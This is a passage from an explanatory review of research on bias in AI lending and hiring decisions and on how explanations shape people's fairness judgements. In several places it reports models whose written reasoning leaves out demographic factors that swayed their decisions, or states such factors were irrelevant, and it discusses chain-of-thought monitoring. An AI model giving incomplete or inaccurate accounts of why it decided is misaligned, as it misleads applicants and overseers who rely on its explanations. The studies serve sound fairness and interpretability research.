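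These results may exaggerate what a lender would see. The models were small by current standards, with seven to eight billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format the models were trained on. The applications also omitted credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file.

### Group associations inside the model

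Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for influences that its text leaves out. Karvonen and Marks compared the numbers for prompts about people of different races or genders and calculated the direction in which they differed. They then removed the difference. If v is the list of numbers at some point in the model, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups, the edited list is

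v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose v · u is 3 for one candidate and 1 for another, so the midpoint is 2. After the edit, it is 2 for both, and everything unrelated to u stays the same. Applying this edit throughout the open models reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. Since the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, this is good evidence that internal information about race and gender caused the gaps. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. But Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models, whereas the reasoning they had searched came from commercial ones.

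A model can also have associations with groups when its decisions look even. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) calculated a direction from statements by experts and novices, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and used it to measure how strongly a model represented someone as competent. They then pushed the model's internal numbers along this direction to check whether it affected decisions. In the smallest model, a push towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and a push away from it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

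Fuentes and Mueller then had the models answer work questions from users who mentioned their race, gender or income. The measure of competence differed between groups, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender. In the hiring task, the internal signals also differed, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a model's internal competence score is 2.0 for a man and 1.8 for an equally qualified woman. If it recommends anyone who scores above 1.0, it recommends both candidates. If the employer asks for a stricter selection and the cutoff rises to 1.9, it recommends only the man. This is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that gaps returned when they asked for the top 10%, although they did not measure such scores.

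An internal difference that never affects a decision harms no applicant, so it is better to treat it as a reason for further tests than as discrimination. The study covers three small, older models, and with 111 CVs it could have missed modest differences in hiring rates. Its measure of competence was also imperfect, since in Llama-3-8B rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones.

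### How much the omissions matter

Some models do mention demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one factor related to race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. Arcuschin and colleagues describe Grok as the most transparent of the seven models. But in loan decisions, Grok often wrote that a person's background was irrelevant, which the program counts as citing it. If the background did change the decision, that statement would be false, and arguably worse than not mentioning the background. Grok may also have had less to disclose. Of the 30 factors that the program flagged in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and Grok cited 10 of the remaining 13.

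An omitted factor may also be legitimate. An employer might reasonably value good English or a well-written application, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. But an explanation that omits a legitimate factor is still incomplete. If formal writing was a principal reason for refusing credit, a US lender would have to tell the applicant, even if the preference was sensible. Such a factor will rarely be a principal reason, because the average effects are only a few points, but it could decide borderline cases.

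However, a model's written reasoning may become more faithful when a task requires it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that support this, and Karvonen and Marks suggest it as one reason their CV reviews were so uninformative. A model can easily find plausible arguments for or against a candidate, but it may be unable to solve a long calculation without writing down the steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

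This is a good argument for keeping the reasoning, especially where a model has to add up an applicant's income from several documents. An error in the sum would probably be visible. But even with the right figure, the model has to judge whether the income is high enough, and it can do that without writing down everything that influenced the judgement. To find out whether the applicant's name affected the judgement, the lender would have to change the name and run the application again.

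## What people conclude about fairness from an explanation

Few people who read an explanation can change the name on the application and run it again. A refused applicant has only the letter, and a loan officer who reviews the model's recommendations may have little time for each one. Experiments on what such readers conclude measure three different things:

- Perceived fairness is how fair people say a model or decision is.
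- Detection is whether people rate an unfair model as less fair than a fair one.
- Decision fairness is whether people's own decisions treat groups more equally when they have an explanation.

An explanation can help people judge whether a model is fair without making their decisions fairer, and vice versa. A loan officer might recognise that a model is biased against women and follow its recommendations anyway, or call the model fair and still approve more women than it recommends.

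### Four explanations of the same prediction

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied how fair people perceive a model to be and whether they detect unfairness. They asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The software was a simple model with five inputs, including race, trained on the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Each participant judged one of two versions. Being Black raised the estimated odds of reoffending by about 19% in the version trained on the original records, and lowered them by about 4% in the version trained on adjusted records.

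Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7, and saw one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs for the effect of each input in the model |
| Demographic | The share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome |
| Counterfactual | Changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction |
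| Case-based | The share of past defendants with the same record who had the predicted outcome |

On average, people noticed the difference between the models and rated the original one as less fair. They also rated a prediction as less fair if changing the defendant's race would have reversed it, especially when they saw a counterfactual or case-based explanation. Counterfactual explanations lowered these ratings most, because people who saw them were told outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

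This worked only for people who objected to the use of race. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they did not rate the original model as less fair. The effect specific to counterfactuals became significant only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for these views, so it needs confirmation.

Counterfactual explanations would also reveal the problem less often in practice than in the study. Race affected every score in the original model, but changing it alone reversed only 23 of about 1,000 test predictions. Dodge and colleagues deliberately included two of these cases among the six each participant saw. A randomly chosen counterfactual explanation would have had only about a 2% chance of mentioning race. One participant who judged the original model wrote that a rationale was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

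### Gendered words and overridden recommendations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also measured what people decided. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and judge whether each person was a professor or a teacher, which is similar to what recruiters do when they search online for candidates. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They all saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were correct. The six errors all followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

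One group saw no explanation. The other two groups each saw words that LIME had highlighted to explain the predictions of one of two real models. The models agreed on all 14 biographies, but one used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
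|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often people mistook professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The two models made identical recommendations for these biographies, so their errors affected women and men identically. People still rated the model whose explanations highlighted job-related words one point fairer and followed its recommendations more often. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words were gendered.

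The extra overrides halved the gap for professors without making people more accurate. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct recommendations, and the ratio between the two did not improve. Because every mistake in this test followed a stereotype, even overriding the AI at random would tend to narrow the gap. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin for every biography would, on average, have had no gap and an accuracy of 50%.

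Perceived fairness was closely related to how often people overrode the AI. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair. But people who gave low ratings were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. If a model uses a protected attribute to correct a disparity, a reader who objects to that use might therefore override the model's fairer decisions. However, Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people viewed sensitive attributes differently after learning that leaving them out can harm disadvantaged groups.

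### Bias through gender and through a women's college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared bias through a protected attribute with bias through a proxy. Their 350 participants predicted whether people would repay small loans on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers added a gender and a college for each borrower. They made late repayment more common among women and used women's colleges as a proxy for gender. Participants saw only the gender or only the college.

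In each round, participants judged five men and five women who had borrowed money, with advice from a model. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so its rate of predicted repayment for women was two-thirds of its rate for men. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the men's rate, below the four-fifths threshold. Some of the people who saw colleges also got a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged another ten borrowers.

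| | Model uses gender | Model uses college |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanations in the first round | People noticed the unfairness more, but their decisions became less equal | No significant change in perceived fairness, and decisions became less equal |
| Effect of disclosure, for people with explanations | They predicted repayment for more women, but the ratio of women's to men's rates did not rise significantly | They noticed the unfairness more, and their decisions became more equal |
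| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | People noticed the unfairness more, but their decisions were no more equal | The same |

The bar charts explaining the model's predictions revealed a bias against women but not a bias against women's colleges. In both cases, people who saw the charts predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. Their decisions were still more equal than the model's alone, but less equal than they would have been without the charts. Their accuracy rose, partly because women in the altered data did repay late more often.

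Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without charts, some people relied on their own impressions of a college's prestige, but with charts they adopted the model's assessment. One wrote of a borrower from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Even after learning about the bias, another participant thought "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

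Disclosure alone was not enough either. When people without bar charts learned about the bias and the link between colleges and gender, perceived fairness fell but decisions did not become significantly more equal. These people knew the model was biased, but not how much the college had affected a particular prediction. Some people with charts recognised the bias but answered "neutral", which Goyal and colleagues counted as agreeing with the model. The study may therefore understate how many people were reluctant to follow the model's predictions.

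Biased advice can also have lasting effects. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped receiving the model's predictions and explanations.

### Showing people the disparity itself

A designer can show readers how the model treats each group, rather than expect them to infer bias from a list of inputs. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, in which 48 people in the United States decided whether to grant parole. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order varied between participants.

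A random number generator produced the charts, half showing high bias and half low, so the charts contained no information about whether a recommendation was correct. The recommendations did not come from a real model either, and they were right half the time for every group.

Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, ignoring which was higher, and averaged these gaps. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce if everyone decided 60% of cases correctly in both groups.

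| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The study concludes that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than when people decided alone. However, balanced recommendations without charts had already produced most of the fall in the gap between Black and white candidates, and adding charts reduced it only slightly more. A more serious problem is that the numbers of decisions were unequal. Someone who decided alone judged only four Black and four white candidates, so a single different decision changed their gap by 25 points. With more decisions, such random differences shrink even if people behave no more fairly.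 Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the figures in the last row suggest that this inequality could explain the whole decline.

The charts may have had some effect. With charts, 63% of parole refusals were correct, compared with 53% with recommendations alone. But random charts could not have helped anyone identify who would reoffend, and Daish and colleagues do not know why people behaved differently. When asked, participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60%. They also rated the system with charts as the hardest to use.

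Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that showing people real group differences can help them detect bias. They tested a dashboard with 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard used four measures of fairness and an overall score to show how software matched 10,000 invented candidates to vacancies. Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that fared worst.

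Forty-two of the 70 people named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Yet the median score on a test of how the measures worked was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. The time people spent on the tasks predicted who would find the right group, but their test scores did not. This makes sense, because the dashboard displayed a score for each group, so people could pick the group with the worst score without knowing how the software had calculated it.

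That would not be enough for someone who had to choose between measures or explain a disparity. Only ten participants used the page designed to help them investigate causes. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, because it was more strongly related to their prior familiarity with fairness measures than to their test scores. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Even specialists can easily confuse the measures. The paper says that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by its own definition a low ratio does.

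Displaying a disparity can also make it seem legitimate. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, most of whom had some technical background, to rate models that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined models:

- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
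- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models differed like this, people tended to rate the last option as fairest, although its lead over the first was not always statistically clear. The first option would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when participants did not know the models' accuracy. They seem to have treated the original gap as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in one group. A hospital that published such figures could therefore reveal a disparity and persuade people to accept it.

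### Explanations that persuade people to reject

An explanation can change people's decisions even when they have no reason to think about protected attributes. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In it, 228 experienced evaluators screened real proposals for a social innovation competition. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a language model, and some received the same recommendations with written explanations.

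Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when an independent panel of experts thought it should advance. The researchers conclude that evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of doing their own checking.

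The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but the same effect could widen a gap between them. The imaginary lender's model wrongly refuses 35% of creditworthy people in group B and 3% in group A. Suppose a loan officer who sees only the recommendations corrects 40% of wrongful refusals in each group, while one who also reads persuasive explanations corrects 20%.

| | Wrongly refused in A | Wrongly refused in B | Gap |
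|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3% | 35% | 32 points |
| Officer with recommendations | 1.8% | 21% | 19.2 points |
| Officer with recommendations and explanations | 2.4% | 28% | 25.6 points |

The explanations are equally persuasive for both groups, but they leave more of the model's errors uncorrected in group B because the model makes more errors there. This is one way explanations could create what Martens and colleagues call an "illusion of accountability". A person reviews every refusal, but the explanation makes the review less effective.

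### Looking for a named attribute

These experiments suggest that many readers check whether an explanation names a protected attribute, object if it does, and are reassured if it doesn't. One participant in the study by Dodge and colleagues called a prediction fair because "it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions", although both inputs can be proxies for race.

There is good evidence that people object when an explanation names an attribute such as gender. In one experiment, people rated a model less fair when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related. In another, people who saw a bar for gender rated the model less fair than people who saw no explanation. Participants generally did not react this way to women's colleges until the researchers told them about the bias. One participant recognised the name of a women's college but was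 still unsure how to find discrimination in the charts.

The evidence that explanations reassure people is weaker. Testing this requires comparing people who see no explanation with people who see one that omits the protected attribute. Goyal and colleagues did this with the college model, and the explanation neither alerted people nor significantly changed how fair they thought the model was. Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask the group without explanations about fairness, so their results cannot show whether job-related words raised the ratings, gendered words lowered them, or both.

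Job-related words led people to correct fewer of the AI's errors about men, which gives some support to the idea that such words reassure people. But the innovation study found a similar increase in compliance where no protected attribute was involved. People may simply find it easier to agree with a recommendation that comes with reasons.

General persuasion could also explain why naming gender reduced the gap between women and men in one experiment and increased it in the other. In the biographies, the highlighted words were chosen to predict gender, so they offered little other reason to agree with the AI. The loan charts showed gender beside the loan amount, occupation and employment status, so a participant could object to the use of gender and still find enough other reasons to refuse the loan. One participant wrote that the negatives "aside from gender" still pointed towards late repayment.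 Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two tasks differed in other ways.

Readers' prior trust in AI can also affect how fair they think a model is. In the loan study, people who trusted AI more rated the college model as fairer, but trust did not affect ratings when the model used gender. When nothing in an explanation seems clearly objectionable, readers may rely on what they already believed about such systems. Two loan officers could then read the same list of income, neighbourhood and job tenure and disagree about whether the model is fair, even though neither has learned how it treats different groups.
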